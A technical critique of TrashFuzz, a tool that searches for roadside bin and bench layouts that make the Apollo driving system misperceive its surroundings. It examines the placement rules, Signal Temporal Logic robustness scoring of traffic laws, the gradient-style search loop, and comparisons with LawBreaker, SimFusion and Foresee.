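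Rule 11 requires a bin's wheels and handles to face away from the road. Its formula multiplies the bin's direction by the road's direction and requires a result below 0.2, but the paper doesn't specify whether this is a dot product or a cross product. The dot product depends on the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is zero whether the wheels face the road or face away from it, and both positions satisfy the formula. The cross product depends on the sine and can distinguish the two positions, provided the road's direction reverses from one side of the street to the other.

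Either product allows about 203 of the 360 degrees, a range that includes bins standing sideways, which Kimble tells its customers to avoid. The yellow and red bins in the example are on the same side of the car but differ by 42 degrees, so valid bins evidently don't have to line up.

The tree formulas use height in place of species. As the paper words it, the guideline allows palms to stand one metre from drains, closer than other trees. The formula applies this one-metre distance to any tree under 1.5 metres tall, but treats a ten-metre palm as a large tree and requires 2.5 metres. A young tree of another species may therefore be slightly too close to a drain, though this probably has little effect on what Apollo's cameras record.

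These mismatches weaken the claim that every layout complies with the guidelines. The misperceptions still count as failures, since Apollo should be able to recognize a bin that stands sideways or behind a bench. But to show that the layout in a particular failure complies, a tester would have to check it against the original documents.

### What "natural" leaves out

Sun and colleagues call a layout natural if it satisfies the twelve rules, and they also describe such layouts as appearing benign to people. The rules don't guarantee this, because a layout can satisfy all of them and still be one that hardly anyone has ever seen. Seven bins of different colours, scattered singly along 150 metres of road with no house nearby, could pass. So could a bench that faces a wall, because only bins have a rule about orientation.

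The formulas omit several conditions in the companies' own guides that would make the bins more typical. Kimble recommends placing a cart at the end of the driveway or on the grass, within two to three feet of the road. *How You Should Place Your Cart and Why It Matters* (Rachael, 2022), a post for Granger, gives a maximum of three feet from the street. The twelve rules set no maximum. If the road in the five-object example is straight and runs in the car's starting direction, the red bin is at least 3.84 metres (12.6 feet) from the edge of the road, because the yellow bin is 3.84 metres closer to the car's path and must also be off the road.

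Time is also missing. The City of Crete asks residents to put carts out the night before collection or by six in the morning, so a row of carts at the kerb is unusual except around collection day.

Homewood Disposal, Kimble and Granger all explain their placement instructions by the mechanical arm that lifts the cart into the truck, which also complicates the premise that such guidelines serve human eyesight. The arm needs space on both sides, a clear path from the road and a cart that faces the right way. Kimble does ask for carts to be visible, but to the driver of the collection truck. Bins placed by these guidelines may look ordinary to other road users, but the companies were not aiming for that.

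The guidelines also come from more than one country, although Sun and colleagues write that they focused on one for consistency. The rules for fixed objects and trees are Singaporean. At least two of the three waste companies are American: Kimble's *Service Area* covers communities in eastern Ohio, and Homewood Disposal's *Garbage and Recycling Pick Up* describes service in the Chicago area and north-west Indiana. The traffic laws in the main experiment are Chinese, so a layout that passes all the placement rules is used in a scene that combines rules from at least three countries.

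The mixture does little harm when the aim is to find faults in Apollo, because software that misclassifies a bin as a pedestrian is a problem in any country. It matters more for the argument that existing road design guidelines are unsuitable for driverless cars, because no single country's guidelines were tested. Sun and colleagues note that testers could formalize any other jurisdiction's rules in the same way, so the study could be repeated with matching guidelines, laws and street maps.

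Showing that layouts are natural in the everyday sense would take different evidence. Researchers could compare them with photographs of real streets to estimate how common they are, much as learned traffic models base realism on recorded driving. They could also show people the simulated streets alongside ordinary ones and ask which look strange. The paper's four research questions concern the validity of the layouts under the rules, the traffic laws that Apollo broke, the efficiency of the search and perception in other driving systems, so they cover neither comparison.

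A rare layout can still be a fair test, because a car on public roads should cope with any legal arrangement of bins. But if a search finds a layout in which Apollo runs a red light, nobody can tell from the twelve rules whether a fleet of cars would meet something similar every day or once in ten years.

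## The search objective: how close a drive came to breaking a traffic law

TrashFuzz scores each simulation run by how close the drive came to breaking a traffic law. Many other tools use the distance to the nearest vehicle instead. That distance shrinks as a collision approaches, but it doesn't measure violations such as running a red light at an empty junction.

TrashFuzz takes its method from LawBreaker, an earlier tool with three of the same authors. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) argued in *LawBreaker* that reaching the destination without a collision is too weak a test, because how the car drives matters too. Traffic laws already set a standard for how to drive, but they must be written as formulas before a program can check them.

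### From a statement to a number

Both tools use formulas in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for describing how numerical signals behave over time. The simplest formula is a comparison such as "speed < 100", which is true or false at each time step. The operators "not", "and" and "or" negate or combine comparisons, while "always", "eventually" and "until" apply them across time steps. For example, "always (speed < 100)" is true if the car stays below 100 km/h at every step of the trace. The last three operators can also have a time limit, so "eventually, within three steps (speed < 0.5)" means that the car nearly stops within three steps.

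STL also gives each formula a robustness value, which measures how far the trace is from violating it. The value follows from the parts of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness value |
| --- | --- |
| speed < 100 | 100 − speed |
| speed > 10 | speed − 10 |
| not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The lower of the two values |
| A or B | The higher of the two values |
| always A | The lowest value of A at any time step |
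| eventually A | The highest value of A at any time step |

"And" takes the lower of its two parts' values because the whole statement fails if either part fails. For the same reason, "always" takes the lowest value across all time steps.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a car that starts from rest and reaches a top speed of 90 km/h. For the rule "always (speed < 100)", each time step scores 100 minus the car's speed, so the first step scores 100 and a step at 0.5 km/h scores 99.5. The drive's robustness value is its lowest score, which is 10, at the fastest step. If a different layout led the car to reach 97 km/h, the value would be 3, and at 104 km/h it would be −4. TrashFuzz counts a value of zero or less as a violation. The drives at 90 and 97 km/h both obey the limit, but the lower value of the second shows that it came closer to breaking it.

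"A until B" requires A to hold up to some time step at which B is true. To calculate it, a program considers each time step as the possible end of the wait. It takes the lower of B's value at that step and A's lowest value so far, then keeps the best result. Suppose a car must stay below 5 km/h until a pedestrian is more than 10 metres away. With invented numbers:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
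| Speed (km/h) | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Lowest value of "speed < 5" so far | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Value of "distance > 10" | −6 | −1 | 4 |
| Lower of the two values | −6 | −1 | −3 |

The best result is −1, so the car broke the rule. At step 1 the pedestrian was a metre too close, and at step 2 the car was already going too fast. If it had been going 4 km/h at step 2, the result there would have been 1 and the car would have obeyed the rule.

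The −1 is a distance in metres and the 1 is a speed in km/h, but the calculation uses both as plain numbers. Measuring speed in metres per second would therefore change some values even for the same drive.

### Splitting a law into violation goals

A single score for a whole law can hide progress towards breaking it. Consider a rule that the speed must always stay above 10 and below 100 km/h, ignoring the start from rest. In one layout, the car's speed ranges from 15 to 60. The lower limit scores 5 (15 − 10) and the upper limit scores 40 (100 − 60), so the rule scores 5, the smaller of the two. In another layout, the speed ranges from 15 to 95. The upper limit's score drops to 5, but the rule still scores 5, even though the car came much closer to speeding. Once a layout slows the car to 10 km/h, the rule is broken, and the single score gives no reason to keep searching for a layout that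 breaks the upper limit.

LawBreaker avoids this by splitting a law into violation goals, which are smaller formulas whose violation implies that the law is violated. TrashFuzz adopts the idea. For a law of the form "always (A and B)", where A and B are comparisons, the derivation has three steps:

1. A comparison cannot be split, so A has one goal, A itself, and B has one goal, B.
2. The goals of "A and B" are the goals of both parts together, which gives A and B.
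3. "Always" goes in front of each goal, which gives "always A" and "always B".

If A fails at any time step, "A and B" fails at that step, and so does the law. In the speed example, the goals are "always (speed > 10)" and "always (speed < 100)", and the search can now make progress on each separately. (Both papers misprint the rule for step 2 by repeating the goals of the first part, but the worked example in the TrashFuzz paper includes both parts.)

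"Or" needs a different rule, which the LawBreaker paper gives but the TrashFuzz paper doesn't. "A or B" is false only if both parts are false, so Sun and colleagues pair each way of breaking A with each way of breaking B. Their example is a law of the form "always, if A or B, then C". It has two violation goals: at some point A is true and C is false, or at some point B is true and C is false. If the law requires a car to stop when a stop line or a junction is near, the search looks separately for a car that fails to stop near a stop line and one that fails to stop near a junction.

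LawBreaker and TrashFuzz score drives with opposite signs. A LawBreaker goal describes the offence, so the search tries to raise the score to zero or more. For example, if the limit is 80 km/h, the goal is "eventually (speed > 80)", and a car that reaches 85 km/h scores 5. A TrashFuzz goal describes lawful behaviour, so the search tries to lower the score to zero or less. The values below use TrashFuzz's signs.

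Sun and colleagues examined 60 relevant Chinese rules for LawBreaker. They could write 57 of them as formulas and test 24 in existing simulators. They considered one rule, which requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff, too vague to formalize. Other rules couldn't be tested because the simulators lacked a suitable map or signal. For example, LGSVL has no railway tracks and no traffic lights with arrows. The 24 testable laws split into 82 violation goals, and the TrashFuzz experiments use the same set.

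### Adding up the goals

TrashFuzz looks for a set of scenarios that together come as close as possible to violating every goal. In symbols, where Θ is the set of goals, Λ is the set of scenarios, and ρ(φ, π_λ) is the robustness value of goal φ on the trace of scenario λ, the objective is:

minimize Σ_(φ ∈ Θ) min_(λ ∈ Λ) ρ(φ, π_λ)

So for each goal, a program takes the lowest value that any scenario has reached, and then it adds these values across the goals. With two goals and three invented scenarios:

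| Violation goal | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always (speed > 10) | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Always (speed < 100) | 30 | 35 | 12 | 12 |
| Sum | | | | 16 |

Scenario 2 comes closest to driving too slowly and scenario 3 comes closest to speeding, so scenario 1 adds nothing to the sum. If a fourth scenario scored −1 and 50, it would violate the first goal and lower the sum to −1 + 12 = 11, even though it is the furthest of all from violating the second. A layout can therefore lower the sum by coming closer than the others to violating a single goal.

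Adding a scenario can never increase the sum, so without a limit on simulation runs, the best set of scenarios would contain every possible layout. The formula also rewards making an existing violation worse, for example by lowering its value from −1 to −5. TrashFuzz prevents this by removing a goal from the set of goals as soon as a scenario violates it.

Mixed units also affect the sum. A speed goal can easily contribute 30 or 40, while a goal about a traffic light or an indicator may contribute 1 or less, depending on how the program turns true and false into numbers. The printed objective has no weights to balance them. In LawBreaker's language, a road without a speed limit has an upper limit of infinity by default. That would make the corresponding goal, and therefore the whole sum, infinite unless the program left that goal out.

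### A red-light law as a formula

LawBreaker's formulas describe the road from the driver's point of view. They use variables such as the colour of the light ahead, whether a stop line lies within a given distance, and whether another vehicle has priority. Because a formula refers to "the traffic light ahead" rather than to a particular light, it works at any junction and doesn't need rewriting for each map.

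Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, except to turn right without hindering others. LawBreaker's main formula for this rule requires the car's speed to fall below 0.5 km/h within three time steps whenever the light ahead is red, a stop line or junction is within 2 units of distance, and the car isn't turning right.

"If P, then Q" means the same as "not P, or Q", so its value is the higher of the values of "not P" and Q. Suppose the whole condition P scores 1 when it holds and −1 when it doesn't. These scores and the speeds below are invented. In this example, the light stays red and both cars go straight.

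| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping car: speed (km/h) | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping car: condition holds | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stopping car: value | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other car: speed (km/h) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Other car: condition holds | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Other car: value | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

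At step 2, the stopping car is near the line at 6 km/h. "Not P" scores −1, but the car reaches 0 km/h within three steps, so Q scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The higher value is 0.5. This is the lowest value in the car's row, so it is the value of the whole drive. At the same step, the other car scores −1 for "not P" and 0.5 − 20 = −19.5 for Q. The higher value is −1, so this car has broken the law.

Every car that stops completely at a red light gets a robustness value of 0.5, whether it braked gently from far away or was about to drive on. Only a car that creeps towards the line at less than 0.5 km/h gets a value between 0 and 0.5. The robustness value therefore gives a search much less guidance about red lights than about speed limits.

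### Permissions that became duties

The way a law is translated into a formula affects what counts as a violation. Article 38 allows vehicles to pass on green, but LawBreaker's formula requires a car to exceed 0.5 km/h within two time steps if the light is green, the stop line or junction is near and nobody else has priority. The article also allows right turns on red, but the formula for right turns requires the car to move within two steps if nobody has priority. A car that waits a little longer before turning violates the formula, even though the article only permits the turn and doesn't require it.

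Sun and colleagues acknowledge that laws are ambiguous and that a test needs something more precise, and they let users change the time limits. The stricter version helps find cars that wait forever at a green light. But a violation of a green-light law may only mean that the car hesitated, which has very different consequences from driving through a red light.

The rule for yellow lights can be impossible to obey. If the stop line is within 3.5 units but the car hasn't reached it, the car must stop within three time steps. If the units are metres, a car doing 50 km/h would cross the line in about a quarter of a second, and it would need well over ten metres to stop even with hard braking. If the light turned yellow when the car was that close, Apollo would break the rule without having misperceived anything.

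### Whose red light?

The red-light formula begins with "if the light ahead is red", so its result depends on whether the trace contains the light's true colour or the colour that perception reported. These differ when Apollo reports green for a red light, which is the case TrashFuzz is meant to find.

The traces presumably record the traffic-light colour that the driving system perceives, though neither paper says so explicitly. LawBreaker builds its trace from messages collected from the driving system, including the status of nearby traffic signals. Sun and colleagues write that the information used for the specifications is "exactly the same as the ADS gets", where ADS is their abbreviation for the driving system. TrashFuzz reuses this approach and also builds its trace from messages within the driving system.

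This was a reasonable choice for LawBreaker, which changes the behaviour of other traffic. Its researchers didn't want to blame the driving system for violations caused by delayed messages, so they judged it by the information it had. In their experiments, the obstacle data came directly from the simulator and were correct by design. They don't say whether the traffic light data also came directly from the simulator. If so, the reported colours matched the true ones and the choice made no difference.

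In a test of perception, however, judging the car by what it perceived excuses the very errors that the test is looking for. The table shows how the rules for red and green lights would apply to a car that is going straight ahead when nobody else has priority:

| True colour | Reported colour | What the car does | Judged by reported colour | Judged by true colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
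| Red | Red | Stops | Lawful | Lawful |
| Red | Red | Drives on | Breaks red-light rule | Breaks red-light rule |
| Red | Green | Drives on | Lawful | Breaks red-light rule |
| Green | Red | Waits | Lawful | Breaks green-light rule |

If the trace contains only the colours Apollo reports, running a red light that Apollo reads as green for the whole approach cannot count as a violation of the red-light rule, because the condition "the light is red" is never true in the trace. The car also satisfies the green-light rule by moving.

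The formula could still detect a violation if Apollo's misreading flickered. It would do so if Apollo reported red at one time step near the stop line, then switched to green and didn't stop within the next three steps. The drive might also break another law, for instance by hindering a vehicle with priority. But Sun and colleagues describe cases in which Apollo always reported green, whatever the light's actual state, and flicker cannot explain how the red-light rule would have detected these. Either the program took the true colour from the simulator, contrary to the description, or the researchers identified the illegal crossings another way, such as by examining drives that had broken a different rule.

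The same problem could affect obstacles. The green-light rule excuses a car that waits for a pedestrian with priority, and LawBreaker uses the pedestrians' positions to determine whether there is such a pedestrian. If those positions come from Apollo's perception, and Apollo misclassifies a bin near a crossing as a pedestrian, the rule would excuse the car for waiting. Article 38's formulas apply only to red, yellow and green lights, so a car could wait indefinitely at a light that Apollo reports as unknown without breaking any of them.

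A tester can avoid this by recording both the light's true colour and the reported colour. If the drive is legal under the reported colour but illegal under the true one, the wrong colour accounts for the violation. If it is illegal under both, the car crossed a light it had correctly recognized as red, which suggests a fault after perception.

### When a true statement scores zero

The red-light example gave a true condition a value of 1, but the TrashFuzz paper defines the value of "x = y" as −|x − y|, which is zero when the two are equal and negative otherwise. Because TrashFuzz counts zero as a violation, an equality counts as violated even when it is true.

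This matters mainly for colours and directions, which often match exactly. A simple inequality such as "speed ≤ 100" also scores zero at exactly 100 km/h and wrongly counts as violated, but a car's top speed during a drive is rarely exactly 100.

The red-light rule contains two equalities, "colour = red" and "direction = right". Rewritten without "if", the rule requires at least one of four statements to be true: the light isn't red, no stop line or junction is near, the car is turning right, or the car stops in time. The rule's value is the highest of the four statements' values. The table applies the printed definitions to two cars that pass a red light at 20 km/h, assuming that the codes for different directions differ by 1 and that a false yes-or-no variable scores −1.

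| Statement | Straight through red | Right turn on red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The light isn't red | 0 | 0 |
| No stop line or junction is near | −1 | −1 |
| The car is turning right | −1 | 0 |
| The car stops in time | −19.5 | −19.5 |
| Highest value | 0 | 0 |

Both drives score zero and count as violations, although the rule explicitly exempts the right turn. Because the scores are identical, no threshold can separate the two drives. Counting only negative values as violations, for example, would clear both the right turn and the car that drove straight through. Giving an equality a positive value when it is true, as in the red-light example, fixes the problem.

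It is unclear whether the actual program has this flaw. Sun and colleagues calculate robustness values with RTAMT, a software library for monitoring STL formulas. According to *RTAMT* (2025), the library supports several notions of robustness, and the printed definitions don't establish which one the program applies to an equality. The result also depends on how the program converts colours and directions into numbers before passing them to the library. A tester could find out by checking the formula "colour = red" on a short trace in which the light is red. Repeating a simulation three times, as Sun and colleagues did for the problems they report, wouldn't reveal the flaw, because the formula would produce the same wrong result each time.

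### Scoring the driving or the perception

Even with the true colour and a corrected equality, the objective measures only how the car drives. Suppose a layout causes Apollo to classify a bin as a bicycle for ten seconds, but the car passes it at the same speed as before. None of the speed goals changes, so the search does not register the perception error. Conversely, if Apollo correctly recognizes a bin close to the lane and slows down for it, the lower-speed goal gets closer to a violation without any misperception.

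Traffic lights are particularly difficult for such a search because colour is a category. For example, one layout might raise the colour network's probability for green from 0.02 to 0.45 at a red light, while another has no effect. If red remains the most probable colour and stays above Apollo's threshold, both layouts lead to a report of red, a complete stop and a robustness value of 0.5. The first may be a small change away from a false green, but the trace doesn't show this. Numbering the colours doesn't help. With red as 1, yellow as 2 and green as 3, yellow would be closer to red than green is, but only because of the numbering.

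Many of LawBreaker's other variables have the same limitation. Of the 16 that describe the ego vehicle's state and movements, only speed, acceleration and braking are numbers. The rest are categories or yes-or-no values, such as which indicator is on or whether the car is overtaking. The formulas treat even the distance to a stop line as a yes-or-no value. For goals that depend on such variables, the objective's value may not change until a layout happens to cause a violation.

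The search could instead score perception errors directly, for example by the share of time steps at which Apollo reports the wrong colour for a traffic light. Suppose a red light is in view for 40 steps. In layout A, Apollo always reports red. In layout B, it reports green for 10 distant steps, then corrects itself and stops. In layout C, it reports green for 36 steps and drives through. The perception scores are 0, 0.25 and 0.9, so a search guided by these scores could move from A through B to C. A driving score based on the true colour would be 0.5 for both A and B and change only at C.

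Such a score needs the true state of the scene, which the simulator has, but not the neural networks' internal probabilities, so the method would still be black-box in Sun and colleagues' sense. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) presents a tool called *SimsV*. It looks for weaknesses in the perception of Apollo 7.0, the version that TrashFuzz tested, and then exploits them to test the whole driving system.

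Many perception errors are harmless, but a perception score can rank them above dangerous ones. Reporting a bin on the verge as a bicycle throughout the drive could score higher than misreading a red light as green for half a second at the stop line. A tester could give more weight to errors near the car's path or a junction, but would have to choose the weights, whereas traffic laws provide an existing standard.

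A single search can use perception error to guide its choice of the next layout, then check the true state of the scene against a traffic law to decide whether the drive failed. Layout B would then be worth developing further, but only layout C would count as a violation.

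## The search loop: choosing which object to change next

A robustness value scores one finished drive, but the search also needs a way to choose the next layout. TrashFuzz changes the objects one at a time, measures how much each change affects the driving, and bases its next layout on the change with the strongest effect.

### The algorithm step by step

The user supplies a traffic law, the number of objects n and a limit on simulation runs. The algorithm that Sun and colleagues print then works like this:

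1. Split the law into violation goals and mark all of them as open.
2. Draw a random layout that satisfies the placement rules. This is the base layout.
3. Simulate the base layout and keep its trace.
4. Make n new layouts, each with a random change to a different object.
5. Simulate each of the new layouts.
6. Calculate the robustness value of every open goal on every new trace. If a value is zero or less, close that goal and save the layout as a test that breaks the law.
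7. If the value is still positive, calculate a difference quotient. If it is larger than the largest so far, ignoring the sign, store it together with the element that changed.
8. Generate the next base layout from the stored element and return to step 3, until no goals are open or the runs are used up.

The difference quotient divides the change in the robustness value by the change in the scene encoding:

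G = (ρ_base − ρ_new) / (E_base − E_new)

Here ρ is the robustness value of one goal and E is the encoding. If moving a bin from 4 to 5 metres right of the car's starting line raises the value from 12 to 15, the quotient is (12 − 15) / (4 − 5) = 3, so the value rises by 3 per metre.

The paper calls this a gradient, but a mathematical gradient has a slope for every number in the encoding. Five objects are encoded as 15 numbers for their positions and angles, so estimating every slope would take 16 runs per round. TrashFuzz needs only six because it changes each object once.

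The encoding is a table, and dividing by the difference between two tables makes sense only if a single number has changed. If a mutation moves a bin forwards and sideways at once, the program has to divide by an overall measure of the change, such as the distance moved, but the paper doesn't define one.

### One round with three objects

Suppose a bench, a yellow bin and a tree stand beside a wide road, and the only open goal is "always (speed > 10)", ignoring the start from rest. The numbers in this example are invented.

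| Object changed | Change (m) | Lowest speed (km/h) | Robustness value | Difference quotient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base layout) | | 22 | 12 | |
| Bench | Forward, 30 to 34 | 20 | 10 | (12 − 10) / (30 − 34) = −0.5 |
| Yellow bin | Right, 4 to 5 | 25 | 15 | (12 − 15) / (4 − 5) = 3 |
| Tree | Forward, 60 to 55 | 21 | 11 | (12 − 11) / (60 − 55) = 0.2 |

No value has reached zero, so the goal has not been met. The bin has the largest quotient, although moving it away from the road let the car drive faster and took the drive further from a violation. If each metre to the right adds about 3, each metre to the left should subtract about 3, so the next layout should put the bin to the left of its original position. At 3 metres to the left, the predicted value is 9, which is lower than the value for the bench.

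In general, the program should lower the encoded number if the quotient is positive and raise it if the quotient is negative. It is unclear whether TrashFuzz does this. The printed algorithm generates the next layout "based on seed", and the seed contains the signed quotient and the changed element, which is enough to find the right direction. But in the accompanying text, the case with the largest absolute quotient becomes the seed for the next round. Taken literally, this means the next round would start with the bin at 5 metres and a value of 15. Such a search would find the objects that affect Apollo most, but it would be as likely to move away from a violation as towards one.

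The text also treats a positive quotient as a sign that the modification raised the robustness value, which isn't always true. It is true of the bin, but the tree's quotient is positive because the robustness value and the tree's forward position both fell. A program that followed this explanation would reverse the tree's move even though the move had helped.

At 3 per metre, the bin would have to move 4 metres to bring the predicted value to zero, which would put it directly in front of the car, where the placement rules forbid it. If the road's edge is 2.5 metres to the right of the car, the bin can move less than 1.5 metres, and the predicted value stays above 7.5. The rest of the reduction has to come from the other objects, or from the bin's angle or type.

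### How far 620 runs go

Adding objects gives the search more ways to cause perception failures in Apollo, but fewer chances to change each object. A round with n objects takes n + 1 runs, one for the base layout and one for each changed layout, so 620 runs allow 103 complete rounds with five objects and 77 with seven. If each round leads to one lasting change, each object can change about 20 times on average with five objects, but only 11 times with seven.

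If the program takes a changed layout as its next base, as the text suggests, it already has that layout's trace and could skip the repeat run. That would allow 123 rounds with five objects and 88 with seven. But a layout with the bin moved the other way is new, so the program has to simulate it.

The printed algorithm checks only the changed layouts for violations, so it overlooks any in the base layout. Suppose the bin moves to 3 metres in the base layout and the car slows to 9 km/h, which breaks the rule. The program uses this trace to calculate quotients but doesn't record the violation. It will probably find the same violation in the next few runs, since most of them leave the bin where it is. Checking the base trace as well would require no extra runs.

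### When the largest quotient is the wrong guide

With 82 open goals and five objects, the program compares up to 410 quotients in a round and keeps only the largest, so its choice can depend on the units used for each goal. Suppose moving a bin by one metre lowers a speed goal from 40 to 37 km/h and a goal about the distance to another vehicle from 4 to 3 metres. The program picks the speed goal because its quotient is 3 and the other is 1, although the move brings the distance goal a quarter of the way to a violation and the speed goal less than a tenth of the way. If speed were measured in metres per second, its quotient would be about 0.8 and the program would pick the distance goal. Dividing each change by the goal's current value would remove this dependence on units.

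The encoding of rotation causes a similar problem. If turning a bench by 90 degrees changes a value by 9, the quotient is 0.1 per degree, far below the yellow bin's 3 per metre. In radians, the quotient would be 5.7, and the bench would rank above the bin. A turn from 359° to 1° is only 2 degrees, but the encoded angle changes by 358 in the opposite direction, so the quotient has the wrong sign and is 179 times too small.

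Object types are only labels, so dividing a change in robustness by the difference between type numbers gives a meaningless quotient. If replacing type 4 with either type 5 or type 12 lowers robustness by 8, the quotients are −8 and −1. The direction is also arbitrary, since we have no reason to expect type 3 to slow the car down just because type 5 speeds it up. A program could instead compare types only by the robustness values they produce.

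Simulation noise also distorts the quotient more when the move is small. If two runs of the same layout can differ by 1 km/h in their lowest speed, a bin with no effect can appear to have a quotient of 10 per metre after a move of 10 centimetres. After a move of 2 metres, the same noise adds only 0.5 per metre. Sun and colleagues kept the average delay of Apollo's modules below 0.1 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. Because the program keeps the largest of many quotients, it tends to select those inflated by noise. Simulating every layout three times and averaging the values would reduce the noise, but it would cut the search with five objects from 103 rounds to 34.

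The printed algorithm never resets the stored quotient between rounds, so one inflated quotient could misdirect the search for a long time. In the example, the bin's quotient of 3 remains the record until another change exceeds it, even if the bin has reached the kerb or the program has already closed the goal. Clearing the record at the start of each round would fix this, and the actual program may do so.

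The paper gives no step size either. Steps of 10 centimetres would move an object at most 2 metres in 20 changes, while the random layouts covered a 150-metre stretch of street. Steps of 10 metres could skip a narrow range of positions in which Apollo misreads the scene. A common compromise is to start with large steps and shorten them as the value approaches zero.

Changing one object at a time can also miss failures that depend on two objects. Suppose Apollo mistakes two bins for a vehicle only when both are near the junction, and neither is there now. Moving either bin alone changes nothing, so both quotients are zero and give the search no basis for choosing either bin. The search can still find the failure if one bin is already near the junction. With seven objects, testing every pair as well would take 29 runs per round and leave time for only 21 rounds.

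Yes-or-no goals often give the search just as little guidance. If every quotient in the first round is zero, the program stores no element, and the paper doesn't explain how the program then generates the next layout.

### LawBreaker's genetic algorithm

LawBreaker works with a population of tests instead of a single base layout, and combines the tests that come closest to violations. Sun and colleagues designed it to search over traffic behaviour. For the comparison with TrashFuzz, they gave it the same table of objects and placement rules, so it can be described in terms of layouts.

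The program starts with a population of random layouts and simulates all of them. For each open goal, it stores the layout that has come closest to a violation so far. The same layout can be stored for several goals. When a layout violates a goal, the program saves that layout and closes the goal.

The program then selects the parents of the next generation. It sorts the stored layouts by robustness value, draws one from the better half and one from the whole list, and keeps the better of the two. It repeats this until it has enough parents. A layout from the worse half can never be selected, because it is always compared with one from the better half, although the researchers describe the second draw as a way to add some uncertainty.

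Crossover combines two parent layouts. If each has five objects, a child might take the bench and the big bin from one parent and the three coloured bins from the other. The combined layout can break a placement rule, for example by putting two bins too close together, but this should be rare because the rules mostly constrain each object separately. The original LawBreaker doesn't cross the positions of vehicles and pedestrians, because that could produce impossible scenarios. The TrashFuzz paper doesn't specify whether roadside objects could exchange positions. If they could exchange only types, crossover would be much less useful.

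Mutation makes random changes to the children. For a continuous number such as a position, the program adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve, so small changes are more likely than large ones. It sets any result outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. The program then simulates the new generation and updates the stored layouts.

Sun and colleagues gave this algorithm 620 runs as well, which they describe as a population of 30 over 20 generations. An initial population of 30 plus 20 further generations of 30 would take 630 runs. The total would be 620 if the two numbers were swapped, with an initial population of 20 plus 30 further generations of 20.

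The genetic algorithm ranks layouts by how close their values are to a violation, without accounting for differences in units, so a yes-or-no goal that is 1 away ranks ahead of a speed goal that is 30 away. TrashFuzz tends to favor speed goals instead, because it looks for the largest change and speeds can change by large numbers.

TrashFuzz should do better when there are few objects and the goals vary smoothly with position, because it can use the measured slope to choose which way to move an object. The genetic algorithm should handle object types and noise better, since it never divides by a change in the encoding. It can also change several objects at once, though it finds a pair of bins like the one above only by chance. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, TrashFuzz violated more goals on average at every number of objects, but the genetic algorithm sometimes did better in individual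 trials.

Neither result shows how much the guidance helps, because the comparison doesn't include a search that draws valid layouts at random. LawBreaker's original experiments included random generation, with 420 runs per trial and four trials in each of six set-ups. The genetic algorithm violated 23 of the 82 goals on average and random generation violated 20. Those experiments changed traffic rather than roadside objects, but they show how much a search can find without guidance.

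### Using a fast simulator for some of the runs

SimFusion, by Sorokin and colleagues, also uses a genetic algorithm, but it saves time by running some scenarios in a simplified simulator. Before the search, it runs a sample of scenarios in both the simplified simulator and a detailed one, and records whether the pass or fail results match. It then trains a classifier on these results to estimate the probability of a match from the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and a pedestrian's distance. During the search, SimFusion uses the simplified simulator if this probability is above 0.8 and the detailed one otherwise.

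Sorokin and colleagues tested the method on Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware, and on FrenetiX, a motion planner. Across 592 paired scenarios, the simulators gave the same result 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of these matching results were passes. Both simulators recorded a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

The table shows the average number of failures per search, over six searches each. The researchers confirmed the failures in the detailed simulator.

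| Scenario | Search time | Simplified only | Detailed only | SimFusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crosses (Autoware Mini) | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Vehicle cuts in (Autoware Mini) | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 44 |

The simplified simulators found the fewest failures despite their speed. On average across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulators alone, with 31% fewer runs of them.

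The classifier probably accounts for only part of the gain. When Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with choosing the simulator at random, its lead shrank to 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. If the conditions were otherwise the same, random switching must also have found far more failures than the detailed simulator alone.

However, collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, which is worthwhile only if the tester runs several searches. The method also misses failures. When the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed.

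SimFusion is poorly suited to placement fuzzing because its less detailed simulator bypasses the cameras, so bins cannot cause a misreading there. To decide which layouts need the detailed simulator, the classifier would have to predict from the objects' positions which layouts fool perception, which is what the search is supposed to find out. It would also have to learn from 20 inputs for five objects, while the classifiers in the experiments used between three and ten.

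### Repeating only the risky seconds

Foresee, the tool from *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, starts with a complete run in which nothing went wrong. It looks for moments when another road user crossed the ego vehicle's path or came close to it, and checks whether a slightly different speed or direction would have brought the two closer. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each. It makes four variants of each clip by replacing the nearest road user with another model or changing its steering, then simulates them.

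The researchers tested Foresee on two end-to-end driving systems in CARLA, using 10-second clips around up to four risky moments per drive. For InterFuser, Foresee found an average of 94 collisions, compared with 33 when a program chose the moments at random. For TransFuser, the difference was much smaller, 28 compared with 21. An exhaustive search that made a clip around every second of InterFuser's drives found 233 collisions, so Foresee missed about 60% of them. But Foresee found 14.6 collisions per hour, compared with 3.5 for the exhaustive search.

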